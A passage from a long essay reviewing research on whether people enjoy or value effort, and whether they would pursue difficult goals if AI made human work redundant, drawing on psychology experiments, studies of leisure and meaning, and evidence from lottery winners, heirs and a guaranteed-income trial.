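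Deep redundancy would also affect goals that concern only the person herself. A woman who runs to be fit would lose her reason to run, unless she specifically wanted to become fit by running. Raising children is partly protected for another reason. A machine might be the better carer by every measure, but a small child who has a nightmare wants her own father to come, and he wants to go himself.

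For now, machines are making human effort redundant in some areas but not others. Aaronson still unloads the dishwasher, and two days before the Riemann proof he and his wife were discussing a water leak in their house that no AI was going to fix. A researcher whose field machines have taken over can still find difficult work that somebody needs done, though she may not want it if she loved number theory.

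## Do people enjoy effort or only put up with it?

When nobody else needs people's efforts, they will keep making them only if they get something out of it themselves. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed what he called the Aristotelian Principle: other things being equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and they enjoy it more the more developed the ability or the more complex its use. Someone who plays both chess and draughts well will usually prefer chess, because it calls for subtler and more varied skill.

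Rawls described this as a tendency and allowed for exceptions, such as his mathematician who counts blades of grass. He also accepted that people stop learning when the strain of learning more outweighs the added pleasure. If he was right, people with secure incomes should take up harder pastimes as their skills improve, and the motivational claim is probably too pessimistic.

But the principle is about using an ability, and a violinist can love playing Bach while hating to practice scales. It also leaves open what people enjoy. A man who goes climbing every weekend may like the straining itself, or he may dislike it and put up with it for the view and the pride. Or hard work may have brought him rewards so often that he now finds hard things attractive. These motives look alike from the outside, but abundance would affect them differently.

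### The law of less work

Psychologists have mostly been less hopeful than Rawls. In 1943 Clark Hull formulated the "law of less work": if two courses of action bring the same reward equally often, an animal "will gradually learn to choose the less laborious behavior sequence" (quoted in David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024, *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*). Rats learn to avoid the more tiring arm of a maze. According to *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort*, people likewise prefer the less mentally demanding of two tasks, even when both take the same time and carry the same risk of error. Some will even accept physical pain to avoid mental effort.

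People also value a reward less if they have to work for it, which psychologists call effort discounting. If someone doesn't mind whether she does an easy memory task for 1.40 euros or a hard one for 2 euros, the extra effort has reduced the value of the larger payment by 60 cents, or 30 per cent. *Cognitive effort investment* cites evidence that the discount is smaller for people with a high "need for cognition", a trait that psychologists measure with statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve".

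Hull's law applies only when the easier and harder courses bring equal rewards. At present, the harder course usually brings a greater reward. Someone who trains as a nurse earns more than someone who doesn't, and a careful cook gets a better dinner. If machines made human effort redundant, many of these rewards would become equal, since a machine would make the same dinner for people who never learned to cook. So the law could matter more under abundance than it does now.

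### Does hard thinking feel bad?

A preference for the easier task doesn't prove that the harder one feels bad, so David and colleagues looked for evidence about feelings. They collected studies in which people did a task and then filled in NASA's standard workload questionnaire. People rated how hard they had to work to accomplish their level of performance and, separately, how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they were. The collection covered 358 tasks, 170 samples and 4,670 people, including surgeons operating on real patients, fighter pilots in simulators, and people trying to find their way around a virtual Paris railway station.

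The tasks that took more effort were also more frustrating. On a 100-point scale, a group that rated its task 20 points more effortful than another group did was typically about 17 points more frustrated.

David and colleagues then checked whether any of 15 features of the tasks or the people weakened this link. Only the continent made a significant difference. The link was weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America, though still clear. It was about equally strong whether or not people's training fitted the task, and whether the task was varied or repetitive. This is some evidence against Rawls, who would presumably have expected effort to bother people less when they were using trained abilities in complex ways.

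Some researchers conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. In their view, millions of people play chess because winning and feeling competent make up for the unpleasantness of thinking. A player who truthfully says she enjoys chess may therefore not enjoy the effort it takes.

This may be true of chess, but the data support a weaker conclusion. Average frustration across all the tasks was only about 35 out of 100, so most of this effort was not very unpleasant. NASA's questionnaire also has no question about enjoyment. If a climber were both frustrated and delighted on a difficult route, it would record only the frustration. David and colleagues also point out that they compared group averages, which don't show that a particular person feels worse whenever she tries harder.

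*Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (Grund, Roelle and Schmid, 2026), a reply published in the same journal in February 2026, gives two reasons why the conclusion is premature. First, the effort question measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. Someone who struggles with a badly designed ticket machine will say that she had to work hard, and will be annoyed, but she may not have thought deeply about anything. Second, the studies may not have included activities that people began of their own accord. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that in those activities, more mental effort goes with less bad feeling.

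The best known of these theories is self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. They hold that people are most likely to do something for its own sake when it meets their needs to make their own choices, feel competent and feel connected to others. David and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection. They reasoned that if intrinsic motivation made effort pleasant, the link between effort and unpleasant feelings should be weaker in tasks that let people make decisions, gave them feedback or had them work with others. They found no sign of this.

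That answers only part of the objection. David and colleagues counted a task as giving people control if, for example, drivers in a simulator could choose between a country road and a city street. But those drivers were driving because a researcher had asked them to. The effort that matters under abundance is voluntary, and these studies probably contain little of it. David and colleagues also concede that participants usually got the same pay however hard the task was, so some may have resented getting no extra pay for harder tasks rather than the thinking itself.

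### Effort people choose

A smaller study suggests that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports*, Van Kessel, Ashburner and Risko (2023) had 182 people watch an eleven-minute statistics lecture, then asked them how much mental effort it required and how much they had chosen to invest.

People who said they had chosen to invest more effort reported more positive feelings (a correlation of 0.51) but not more negative ones. They also liked the lecture better and were more willing to watch another like it. People who said the lecture had required more effort reported more negative feelings (a correlation of 0.28) and not significantly more positive ones. NASA's question about how hard people "had to" work sounds much closer to required effort, which supports Grund and colleagues' doubts about it. Positive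 and negative feelings were also uncorrelated, so a measure of frustration can't be used as a measure of enjoyment.

Van Kessel and colleagues suggest that people dislike effort when they feel they have no choice, much as self-determination theory predicts. But the causation could run the other way, with people choosing to concentrate on the lecture because they enjoyed it. People who say they chose to do something may also feel some pressure to say they liked it. The study didn't include anyone who had chosen to learn statistics in their free time.

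*Mental effort and discomfort* also suggests that effort is not simply a form of discomfort. People doing a demanding memory task rated both as they went along. Their effort ratings tended to fall while their discomfort ratings rose, and only discomfort predicted whether they would be willing to do the task again.

Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, argue that an activity feels effortful when we have to resist a signal to do something else, such as boredom, tiredness or temptation. In their example, a woman starts a difficult book for her book club while wishing she could turn on the television. Half an hour later she is engrossed, and reading no longer feels like an effort, although the sentences are as hard as before. A teenager absorbed in a demanding video game would find it more of an effort to stop and eat her supper than to keep playing.

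On this account, people can exert themselves for hours without feeling effort, so the Aristotelian Principle could be true even if the feeling of effort is always unpleasant. Absorption helps less with physical exertion, because a person with tired muscles keeps feeling the urge to stop and has to keep resisting it. Holton and Holton give the example of cycling up a steep hill to a party, which stays hard work even if you learn on the way that Beyoncé has turned up.

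Their account also suggests that the hardest part of a voluntary pursuit may be starting it. The reader is most tempted by the television before she becomes absorbed in the book. At work, people used to get past this stage because they had no choice. There is some evidence that people find it harder to get going without an outside push. In *Dissociating self-generated volition from externally-generated motivation*, 28 volunteers were more inclined to avoid mental effort when they had to motivate themselves than when the motivation came from outside. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will start more hard things merely because they are free to.

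### Liking what effort produces

Even if effort is unpleasant, it can make its results more satisfying. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that people and animals avoid effort, yet sometimes value things because they required it. In the most familiar example, the IKEA effect, people will pay more for something they have successfully assembled themselves than for the same thing assembled by an expert.

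Something similar happens with membership of a group. *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* recounts a classic experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, in which women had to read sexual material before they could join a discussion group. Those who read the more embarrassing material rated the group more highly, although the discussion they then heard was the same. Psychologists often explain this as self-justification. Having gone through something unpleasant, people persuade themselves that it was worth it. (The women had put up with embarrassment more than hard work, so this is only indirect evidence about effort.)

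Self-justification can't fully explain why people value things more after working for them, because rats, pigeons, starlings and even locusts do the same with food, and locusts presumably don't need to justify their effort to themselves. Researchers who study animals often explain this by contrast: exertion is unpleasant, so the food that follows seems better than it otherwise would. If that is right, effort adds value to its results because it feels bad. Everything in this part of the review is compatible with David and colleagues' view.

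People sometimes value effort before making any. They give more to a charity when the fundraising involves a five-mile run than when it involves a picnic. But they are less willing to join the run if they know of an effortless way to raise money for the same cause. Inzlicht and colleagues write that effort feels meaningless when an easy alternative is obviously available. In a rich, automated society, an easy alternative would nearly always be available.

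The psychologist Nathalie André, writing with Roy Baumeister and others, has a more positive view of effort that leads to a similar worry. She explains in Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion* that they think effort is neutral, like spending money, and that people avoid wasting it. Ten-month-old babies try harder after they see an adult persevere at a difficult task, and six-year-olds smile more after succeeding at something hard than at something easy. André and her colleagues argue that neither would happen if effort were inherently unpleasant, though the six-year-olds may be smiling because they succeeded, not because they enjoyed the effort.

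If André's theory is right and people avoid only wasted effort, they aren't naturally lazy and will work hard for anything that seems worth it. But automation would turn much useful effort into wasted effort, such as scrubbing shirts that a machine would get cleaner, so the theory is reassuring mainly for people whose goals include doing the work themselves.

### Learning that effort pays

Some people may seek out effort because they have learned to associate it with reward. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger called this learned industriousness. He argued that if effort regularly leads to reward, the sensation of effort itself becomes a sign of reward, as a bell does for a dog that always hears it before dinner. In one of his experiments, which David and colleagues describe, five rats had to run along an alley five times to get food, and another five had to run it only once. The rats that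 had worked harder for their food also worked harder at an unrelated task, pressing a lever. Researchers found that students and children also persisted longer on new tasks after earning rewards for difficult ones.

Those experiments measured behaviour, so the animals and people may only have minded effort less rather than enjoyed it. The experiments also mostly rewarded people for doing well. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, tried to reward effort directly. In their first experiment, 121 people did memory tasks. Some were paid according to how hard they were trying, as measured by their heart and circulation, while others got payments unrelated to effort. Everyone then did maths problems, knowing they would not be paid for them. Those who had been paid for effort chose harder problems. Thomas Goschke, one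 of the researchers, concluded in a statement from TU Dresden (2022) that avoiding challenges may come from a person's learning history rather than human nature.

*The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training with 194 people and looked for signs that they enjoyed the harder problems. The researchers measured effort by the interval between the electrical start of a heartbeat and the moment blood leaves the heart, which shortens as people try harder. People in the trained group earned one cent for each fifth of a millisecond by which the interval shortened, though nobody told them this. The control group received the same amounts in random order. Both groups then added up numbers for no pay, while electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used to smile and frown.

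The smiling muscle was more active in the trained group than in the control group after hard problems, but not before or during a problem. The groups also didn't differ in how much they said they wanted to do the problems or how much they liked them.

Kraus and colleagues say that effort can become rewarding in itself, but their evidence suggests that the reward comes from having made an effort. This timing fits the training, in which the money always came after the work was done. The response they measured, in a muscle used for smiling, could also be relief that a hard problem was over. Kraus and colleagues doubt this because, in the trained group, people whose smiling muscle responded more after hard problems also tended to say they liked those problems more. That argument is reasonable, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and it is odd that a real increase in pleasure would not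 show up in the ratings.

The effect may also be modest. *An experimental manipulation of the value of effort* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared paying people for effort with paying them for performance, and Kraus and colleagues describe the results as similar to Clay's but weaker. In Kraus's experiment, the training lasted about twenty minutes and the test followed immediately. These experiments show that people can learn to seek effort, but not how long they keep seeking it after the rewards stop.

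### Animals with free food

Many kinds of animals will work for food even when identical food is freely available, a behavior psychologists call contrafreeloading. This seems encouraging at first, because the animals exert themselves even though their needs are already met.

Animals may work for food they could get free for reasons other than enjoying the effort. Experimenters often train them to work for food first, so a rat that keeps pressing its lever may only have learned that pressing brings food. An animal that keeps checking a second source of food will also be better off if the free supply runs out. And a rat in a bare cage has little else to do. Contrafreeloading is good evidence that animals don't always take the easiest course. But pressing a lever is hardly a difficult goal, and these experiments don't show whether people with every comfort and endless entertainment would pursue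 difficult goals such as learning the violin.

People who expect abundance to go badly also cite animal research. In 1968 the American researcher John B. Calhoun put four pairs of mice into an enclosure with plentiful food, water and nesting material and no predators. The colony grew to about 2,200, stopped reproducing and eventually died out. Some of the later mice did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. Popular retellings often present these mice as a warning about the effects of comfort.

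The mice in Calhoun's experiment had plenty of food but limited space, and they couldn't leave, so the experiment doesn't test whether abundance alone makes a colony collapse. Calhoun blamed crowding and thought more young mice survived than the colony had social roles for. Testing the effect of abundance would require giving a colony the same food and enough room. Even if that colony collapsed too, mice that stop mating and defending their nests have lost something more basic than an interest in difficult projects.

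### Which motives would survive abundance?

Inzlicht and colleagues offer a formula that helps separate the motives for effort. The expected value of making an effort is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up over the outcomes, plus the value of the effort itself, which is the effort's own reward minus its cost.

Suppose a woman wants a bookshelf that is worth 10 to her. She has a 90 per cent chance of building it successfully, and she values avoiding the work at 4. Building it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so she builds it. If a machine will deliver an equally good shelf with no effort or payment from her, that option is worth 10, and she stops building.

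Suppose she values a shelf more because she built it, as people do in the IKEA effect. If building it makes the shelf worth 50% more to her, the value of building is 0.9 × 15 − 4 = 9.5, and she still orders one from the machine. If building it doubles the shelf's worth, the value of building is 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14, and she builds it herself. In this formula, the extra value is a multiple of what the shelf was already worth to her, so doubling it gives her no reason to build a shelf she has no use for.

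Suppose instead that she enjoys the effort itself, so the work adds 6 in pleasure while its burden still subtracts 4. Then building is worth 0.9 × 10 + 2 = 11, slightly more than getting the shelf from the machine. Even if the shelf is worthless to her, she gains 2 by building it. Someone like this has a reason to work however good the machines become, unless she finds something else she enjoys more.

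A learned liking for effort would look the same at first, but it would probably be less durable. A dog trained to expect food when a bell rings eventually stops responding if the food stops coming. Adults who grew up with jobs and exams might keep their industrious habits for decades, but their grandchildren might never acquire them unless parents and teachers kept rewarding effort that had no other use. The habit wouldn't depend on rewards alone, though, because people also seem to copy hard work from those around them, according to a study summarised in *Inside the Mind* (Lewis, 2026).

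Whether effort is inherently unpleasant therefore matters less to the motivational claim than it first appears. Even if David and colleagues are right about chess, a machine can't give a player the satisfaction of beating her brother, so she still has a reason to put up with the thinking. But what she gets out of chess has to be worth more to her than whatever she could enjoy without effort, and that may be hard if entertainment keeps improving. It would help if people also found effortful pastimes more meaningful, whether or not they found them more pleasant.

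People who like effort for its own sake would be the least affected by abundance, but we know least about them. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that there is much more evidence that people value the products of effort than that they value effort itself. Their evidence that people value effort itself includes mountaineers' and endurance athletes' accounts of why they love their sports, which they admit are anecdotal.

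## Does effort make leisure more meaningful?

We can't learn much about people who have never wanted to climb from mountaineers' accounts of why they do. More recently, Michael Inzlicht's laboratory at the University of Toronto has run larger studies, asking participants about meaning as well as pleasure. People can find an activity meaningful without enjoying it. *Doing it the Hard Way*, a Hidden Brain podcast interview with Inzlicht, uses the example of parents with small children. When asked during the day, they often say they are exhausted and stressed, yet they also describe raising a child as an incredible source of meaning. If learning the violin is similar, people might keep at it through years when it isn't much fun.

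### Sudoku, videos and tax returns

*Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* (Campbell, Depow and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,569 people in total. In the first study, 1,145 people rated activities they thought took more effort as more meaningful but less enjoyable.

In ratings of this kind, Inzlicht told Hidden Brain, people are given a list of 40 to 50 everyday activities, such as bathing, working out, going to a party and doing their taxes. They rate how effortful each one usually is, how much pleasure it gives them, and how meaningful, important and purposeful it is. These ratings can't show that effort creates meaning, because people also try harder at things that already matter to them. Caring for a sick child, for example, is hard work, but it would matter just as much if it were easy.

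The next three studies were experiments in which the researchers chose the activities. Two, with 375 and 389 people, compared Sudoku with watching videos, and people found Sudoku more meaningful. But a puzzle also gives people something to do and an answer to find, so effort may not explain the difference. The third experiment, with 400 people, made a closer comparison by replacing the videos with an undemanding game called Click-to-Reveal, and people still found Sudoku more meaningful. In these experiments, extra effort stopped adding meaning once people were working fairly hard.

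In the last study, 260 people reported on their activities during daily life. They found leisure more meaningful, and no less enjoyable, when it took more effort. Other activities tended to be less enjoyable when they took more effort.

This is the most hopeful result of the five, but it seems to conflict with the first study, where effort went with less enjoyment. That study's list of activities mixed hobbies with chores like tax returns, which may explain the conflict. Another, less encouraging explanation is that people who hate running give it up, so a survey of everyday life mostly finds runners who like it. The result therefore doesn't show that someone who now spends her evenings watching films would enjoy the violin if she took it up. The experiments avoid this problem, but they only had people work on a puzzle for an hour or less.

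### Finding meaning in adding three

Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht (2025), in *Experimental evidence that exerting effort increases meaning*, also tested pointless tasks, which, unlike Sudoku, aren't designed to be satisfying. In one, people saw a four-digit number and added 3 to each digit, so that 4152 became 7485. Others added 0, so they only had to remember the number and repeat it. Those who added 3 rated the task as more meaningful and more important. In some cases they also felt that they were learning or mastering something.

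In the same line of research, some people wrote a short essay themselves and others prompted ChatGPT to write one. According to Inzlicht, people's own essays earned marks in the high 60s and ChatGPT's earned marks in the 80s, but those who did their own writing found the experience more meaningful. So effort can feel meaningful even when a machine would have produced something better. A harder test would be to show each writer the machine's essay before asking how meaningful the writing had been.

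More effort doesn't always seem to add meaning. Rotman Insights Hub's *Why a work challenge is a good thing* describes preliminary research by Campbell and Inzlicht in which people found more meaning in harder tasks, but only up to a point. Campbell says people seem to like a challenge, "but not too much", and dislike situations where they are bound to fail.

Feelings of competence could explain the limit. Adding 0 is too easy for anyone to feel proud of, while a task far beyond someone's ability only shows her that she can't do it. The best level of difficulty would then depend on the person and rise as she improved. A violin exercise might be hopeless for a beginner, absorbing a year later and dull after five, so she would need to keep finding harder music. Pointless hardship wouldn't help, and Bradford's unlucky novelist, Jones, probably faced far more difficulty than was best for him.

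In the Sudoku experiments, meaning levelled off at high effort but did not fall. It could still fall when a task is hopelessly hard. If meaning only levels off, a person who picks too hard a hobby wastes some effort, but if it falls, she may conclude that hard things aren't for her and return to passive leisure.

Enjoyment seems to drop when a task is too hard. *Leveling up fun*, a study of video games, found that players preferred intermediate difficulty in every game it examined. They also liked succeeding and preferred levels that were about as hard as they had expected. But some people enjoy nearly impossible tasks, and others keep solving a Rubik's Cube long after they have learned how.

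### Flow at work and at home

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi had described this balance decades earlier. He used the word "flow" for the state of a climber or surgeon who is completely absorbed in the activity. *Disentangling the effects of task difficulty and effort on flow experience* (Lu, Van der Linden and Bakker, 2025) describes flow as deep concentration combined with intrinsic motivation. The theory is that people are most likely to enter flow when the challenge of a task matches their skill. If the task is too hard they become anxious, and if it is too easy they get bored. A match isn't enough when both challenge and skill are low, as in stirring tea.

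For *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure* (1989), Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre had 78 people with full-time jobs carry pagers for a week. Whenever the pager beeped, they wrote down what they were doing, how challenging it was, how much skill they had for it and how they felt. A moment counted as flow if both challenge and skill were above that person's own average for the week. By this measure, people were in flow about 54 per cent of the time when they were working and about 18 per cent when they were at leisure. Most aspects of their experience depended more on whether they were in flow than on whether they were at work. Yet they were more likely to wish they were doing something else at work than at leisure.

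A pessimist will say that people are poor judges of what makes their time go well. They feel better when they are challenged but prefer situations where they aren't, and abundance would let them have what they prefer. Csikszentmihalyi suspected that people ignored their own experience and relied on the common belief that work is a burden.

But the wish to be elsewhere may not be a mistake. A nurse can be absorbed in an emergency and still reasonably prefer to be at home with her children. People with full-time jobs are also often tired in the evening, so their leisure may be a poor guide to that of rested people, as Russell would have pointed out. And the study inferred flow from ratings of challenge and skill, a method that favours work because employers set people tasks that use their training. Since flow improved leisure too, these people may have lacked demanding pastimes, which they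 could find without a job.

Iso-Ahola and Baumeister (2023), in *Leisure and meaning in life*, suggest another reason people might prefer their leisure. They review studies in which a sense of freedom, more than anything else, made people regard an activity as leisure. Even a restaurant meal stops feeling like leisure if people have to be there. This is a problem for anyone who hopes leisure will replace work. An employer makes sure people start difficult tasks, but if somebody did the same for their hobbies, the hobbies would begin to feel like jobs.

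### What a pastime can supply

Iso-Ahola and Baumeister divide the need for meaning into needs for purpose, value, efficacy and self-worth. Purpose comes from working toward a future goal or state of fulfilment. Watching television usually offers neither, while playing an instrument offers plenty of goals. These goals can be short-term, like a tennis player's goal of winning today's match and then another next week. Iso-Ahola and Baumeister think such goals add meaning while people pursue them, even if they contribute little to the meaning of a whole life. A choir or a volunteer group can also have goals that last for years.

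In this scheme, value means being able to see oneself and one's life as good. Volunteers get it from helping people, and painters and sailors can get it from belonging to a group that others admire.

Efficacy is roughly the sense of being able to make things happen. Demanding pastimes are well suited to providing it because people can see themselves improve, and they can provide self-worth in a similar way. Hidden Brain interviewed Mary Pan, a Seattle doctor who had signed up for a half marathon on a forest trail and found it covered in snow. After about three miles her toes and fingers were numb, and a colleague had offered to pick her up. She kept going, slipped repeatedly, and was soaked near the end by snow falling from a branch. She concluded that she could do difficult things, which she called a core part of who she is. Finishing probably meant something to her partly because she had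 chosen the effort and could have stopped.

Effort is only one source of meaning, though. *A comparison of transient experiential wellbeing across health enhancing behaviours* used the American Time Use Survey, in which people rate how meaningful their activities are. Respondents rated religious activities very meaningful 76 per cent of the time, volunteering 58 per cent, socialising 54 per cent and physical activity 51 per cent. Reading came last, at 34 per cent, though it often takes more concentration than chatting with friends. Someone who gave up all her difficult hobbies and saw more of her friends might not feel that her life had lost meaning.

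### People who thrive on effort

People also differ in how much meaning they get from effort. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, by Campbell, Joanne Chung and Inzlicht, measured this as a personality trait in 3,323 people, including students, other adults and military veterans. The questionnaire has ten statements, such as "When I push myself, what I'm doing feels important". People who scored high did more challenging athletic and educational activities in their leisure time, and enjoyed them more. They were also more satisfied with their lives and jobs and had less burnout and distress. Their scores predicted these outcomes up to a year and a half later.

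That doesn't show that finding effort meaningful makes people happy. People who have succeeded through hard work have good reason both to be satisfied and to think well of effort, and according to Rotman Insights Hub, high scorers also tend to have higher-status jobs and larger incomes. Some of the statements, such as "When I try my hardest, my life has meaning", are close to direct measures of well-being.

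Another statement on the questionnaire is "When I work hard, it rarely makes a difference", and agreeing with it presumably lowers a person's score. Under redundancy, many people could truthfully agree with it about most of what they do, so the trait might become less common. Inzlicht and Campbell warn that the trait is more likely to decline in people whose work stops challenging them. They also suspect, but have not shown, that people can develop it.

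### Is the feeling a good guide?

The experiment with the four-digit numbers shows that effort can make a task feel meaningful. It also gives us a reason to distrust that feeling, since adding 3 to each digit is no more worthwhile than adding 0. People who find a pointless task meaningful because it was hard may make the same mistake about larger projects.

Some of the meaning people find in effort may be self-justification. Inzlicht once spent more than six hours on a hot, badly guided hike in Turkey that he found close to torture. He later saw it as meaningful, but accepts that he may have talked himself into this. Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025), in *Effort paradox redux*, also consider the possibility that effort has no value of its own, and that people credit it with good feelings that come from the outcome. Erik Bijleveld says in Radboud University's *Thinking hard 'hurts'* that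 people do Sudoku mainly for the reward.

Attention is another possible explanation. Sudoku is hard to do while thinking about something else, and *Meaning and attention intertwined experimental and experience sampling findings* (Tam, 2025) links the meaning people find in things to the attention they pay to them. If attention explains the difference, an excellent film might feel as meaningful as a puzzle, and the videos in the experiments may not have been gripping enough.

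Culture probably contributes too. Many people have learned to admire hard work and feel bad about idleness. *Leisure Guilt* (2026) reports four studies of people's unease about taking leisure when they could be productive. Tonietto, in *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, found that people enjoyed leisure less when prompted to think of it as wasteful. Effortful leisure may feel meaningful partly because it looks like work and so spares people guilt. If hardly anyone worked, that guilt might fade. People would then enjoy easy leisure more, but they might get less meaning from difficult hobbies.

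The feeling of meaning still has some value. A person who wants to feel that her life is meaningful gets what she wants from a hard pastime, and a feeling of competence is often accurate, since someone who practises the violin does get better at it. But premise 4 is about whether difficult striving makes a life better, and people's ratings are only weak evidence for that unless feeling that a life is meaningful is what makes it good. A hedonist may be unimpressed, because in the first study in the Sudoku paper, the more meaningful activities were less enjoyable.

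### Could it replace a job?

Campbell and colleagues write that effortful leisure may "supplement or replace" the purpose people used to get from work. The evidence that it can supplement that purpose is fairly good. In several experiments, people found a harder activity more meaningful than an easier one, and in daily life, people found demanding leisure more meaningful and no less fun. Iso-Ahola and Baumeister call leisure an additional source of meaning rather than a substitute for work.

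The evidence for "replace" is much weaker. None of these studies followed people who had left work for good and took up something difficult in its place. A job can also give people colleagues, a routine and the knowledge that somebody needs them, which a Sudoku puzzle doesn't. There is some theoretical support for replacement. *How Does Search for Meaning Lead to Presence of Meaning*, a study of Korean soldiers, draws on the idea that people who lose meaning in one part of life try to rebuild it in another where that is easier, such as leisure. Scripter's displaced designer might eventually manage this, but finding out would require following people like her for years.

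People would also have to choose the demanding pastime, and knowing that it would be worthwhile may not be enough to make them do so. After a long day near the end of a trip to Japan, Inzlicht's wife went to a park in Tokyo to see the cherry blossoms. Inzlicht, who has spent years studying the value of effort, wanted to go back to the hotel and scroll through the news, so he missed what were apparently the most beautiful blossoms of the trip.

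## What do people do when they no longer need to work?

Inzlicht skipped the cherry blossoms on one tired evening, but people who don't need to work face similar choices every day for years. Several groups have already lived without needing to work, including lottery winners, heirs, retired people and aristocrats. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on many such groups to learn how people might fare if AI took over most jobs. It cites a recent poll in which 67 per cent of Americans said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

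At most, these groups had income without work, so we can't learn from them how people respond when their work is no longer needed. Researchers have also mostly asked whether people kept their jobs and were satisfied with their lives. We can't tell from the answers whether anyone took up a difficult pursuit, such as learning the violin.

### Windfalls

Lottery winners make a good test because chance decides who wins a large prize and who wins a small one. According to Chan and colleagues, 85 to 89 per cent of winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working. In one of these, a 2005 survey of Swedish winners (Furaker and Hedenus, *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, 2009), fewer than 12 per cent had quit.

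Economists using tax records have found that lottery winners earn less after they win. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) found that American households earned about $2.30 less a year for every extra $100 of wealth. That is equivalent to giving up about 50 cents of pay for each extra dollar of unearned income in a given year. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) found a smaller effect in Sweden that began at once and lasted more than ten years. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, lowered the winner's earnings over the first decade by roughly 80,000 kronor, or half a year's average income.

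These findings are consistent with the surveys. Half a year's income spread over ten years is 5 per cent of income a year. A winner who cut her hours by that much would count as "still working" in a survey, but her earnings would fall in the tax records. Most of the Swedish fall came from shorter hours. In Furaker and Hedenus's survey, 24 per cent of winners had taken unpaid full-time leave, 16 per cent had reduced their hours, and 62 per cent had done neither and had not quit. The minority who left work altogether still accounted for about half of the American response, and for 40 per cent of the Swedish response over five years, according to *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024).

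Many of these winners were not rich enough to stop working for good, since someone with $140,000 still needs a wage eventually. An American survey cited by Chan and colleagues is a better test because the average prize was $7.2 million in today's money. Those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, but a few enormous prizes could have raised that figure, so we don't know how many of them could have retired comfortably. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity and if their jobs were psychologically rewarding, which suggests that some of them weren't working for the pay.

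There is little sign that lottery winners attempted harder things at work. Cesarini and colleagues found that winners were no more likely to change employer, industry or occupation, and were less likely to be self-employed. They may have pursued difficult goals outside work, which tax registers don't record. Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, largely because their finances had improved.

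Heirs are a less clear case. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie argued in 1891 that a father who leaves a fortune usually "deadens the talents and energies" of his heir and tempts the heir to lead a less useful and worthwhile life. *The Carnegie Conjecture* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1993) tested this with American tax returns from before and after people inherited. An unmarried person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000.

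In a review, *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply*, the economist Donald Cox cites figures showing that 18.2 per cent of the single workers with large inheritances had stopped working within two to three years, against 4.6 per cent of those with small ones. Most of those with large inheritances kept working, though few people could have lived on $150,000 for life even in 1982. Those who stayed in work hardly changed their hours. Cox cites an estimate that a man who inherited $125,000 would work only 14 fewer hours a year.

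Even the difference in quitting may not be due to the money alone. Parents may leave more to children who earn little, and some people give up work to nurse a dying parent shortly before they inherit. A more hopeful finding is that heirs are more likely to go into business for themselves, but family background may explain this. Cox points out that people who will inherit only later also start more businesses. The Swedish lottery is better evidence on this point because chance assigned the money, and it found that self-employment fell.

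But Carnegie's claim was about talent and usefulness, and Holtz-Eakin and colleagues measured employment. On this test, an heiress who leaves an insurance office to become a serious painter is evidence for Carnegie, while one who keeps a nominal post in the family firm is evidence against him. He was presumably also thinking of sons who grow up expecting a fortune, and much of the damage to them would happen long before they inherited. In the tax data, people due to inherit more were already less likely to be working, which hints at this effect. Holtz-Eakin and colleagues open with a newspaper profile of Warren Kendall, an heir to an insurance fortune who fits Carnegie's description. He had never held a job or wanted one, and estimated that he had taken about 250 cruises.

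### A thousand dollars a month

Vivalt and colleagues studied what people do with their time when they work less. In their trial, which the research group OpenResearch helped to run, two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 a guaranteed $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people, assigned at random, got $50 a month. The larger payments raised household income by about 40 per cent. This is far from abundance, because $12,000 a year is too little to live well on and the payments were temporary.

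The recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labour market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. Participants recorded how they spent their days in a phone app, and the biggest increase was in leisure. Recipients spent no more time on exercise, childcare or self-improvement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even small changes.

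Recipients didn't make up for this by studying or starting businesses. They didn't earn significantly more degrees. Those in their twenties may have studied slightly more, while older recipients may have studied less. Recipients were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to say they would start a business, but they weren't significantly more likely to start one. The estimate is consistent with an increase of up to 2.6 percentage points, and the effect seemed to be growing by the third year. The businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine in an apartment block.

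These results are discouraging for anyone who expects people to spend freed time on difficult projects. Recipients had more plans but did about as much as before. However, the average recipient gained only twelve minutes a day, and few people's gains were close to that average. If 3.9 per cent of recipients gave up a 40-hour week, that alone would average about 1.6 hours a week per recipient, slightly more than the whole effect. So perhaps one recipient in 26 gained a lot of free time and most gained hardly any. If a few of them had taken on something difficult, such as learning the cello, the averages would barely have changed. People on low incomes who get a temporary break may also need rest more than a challenge.

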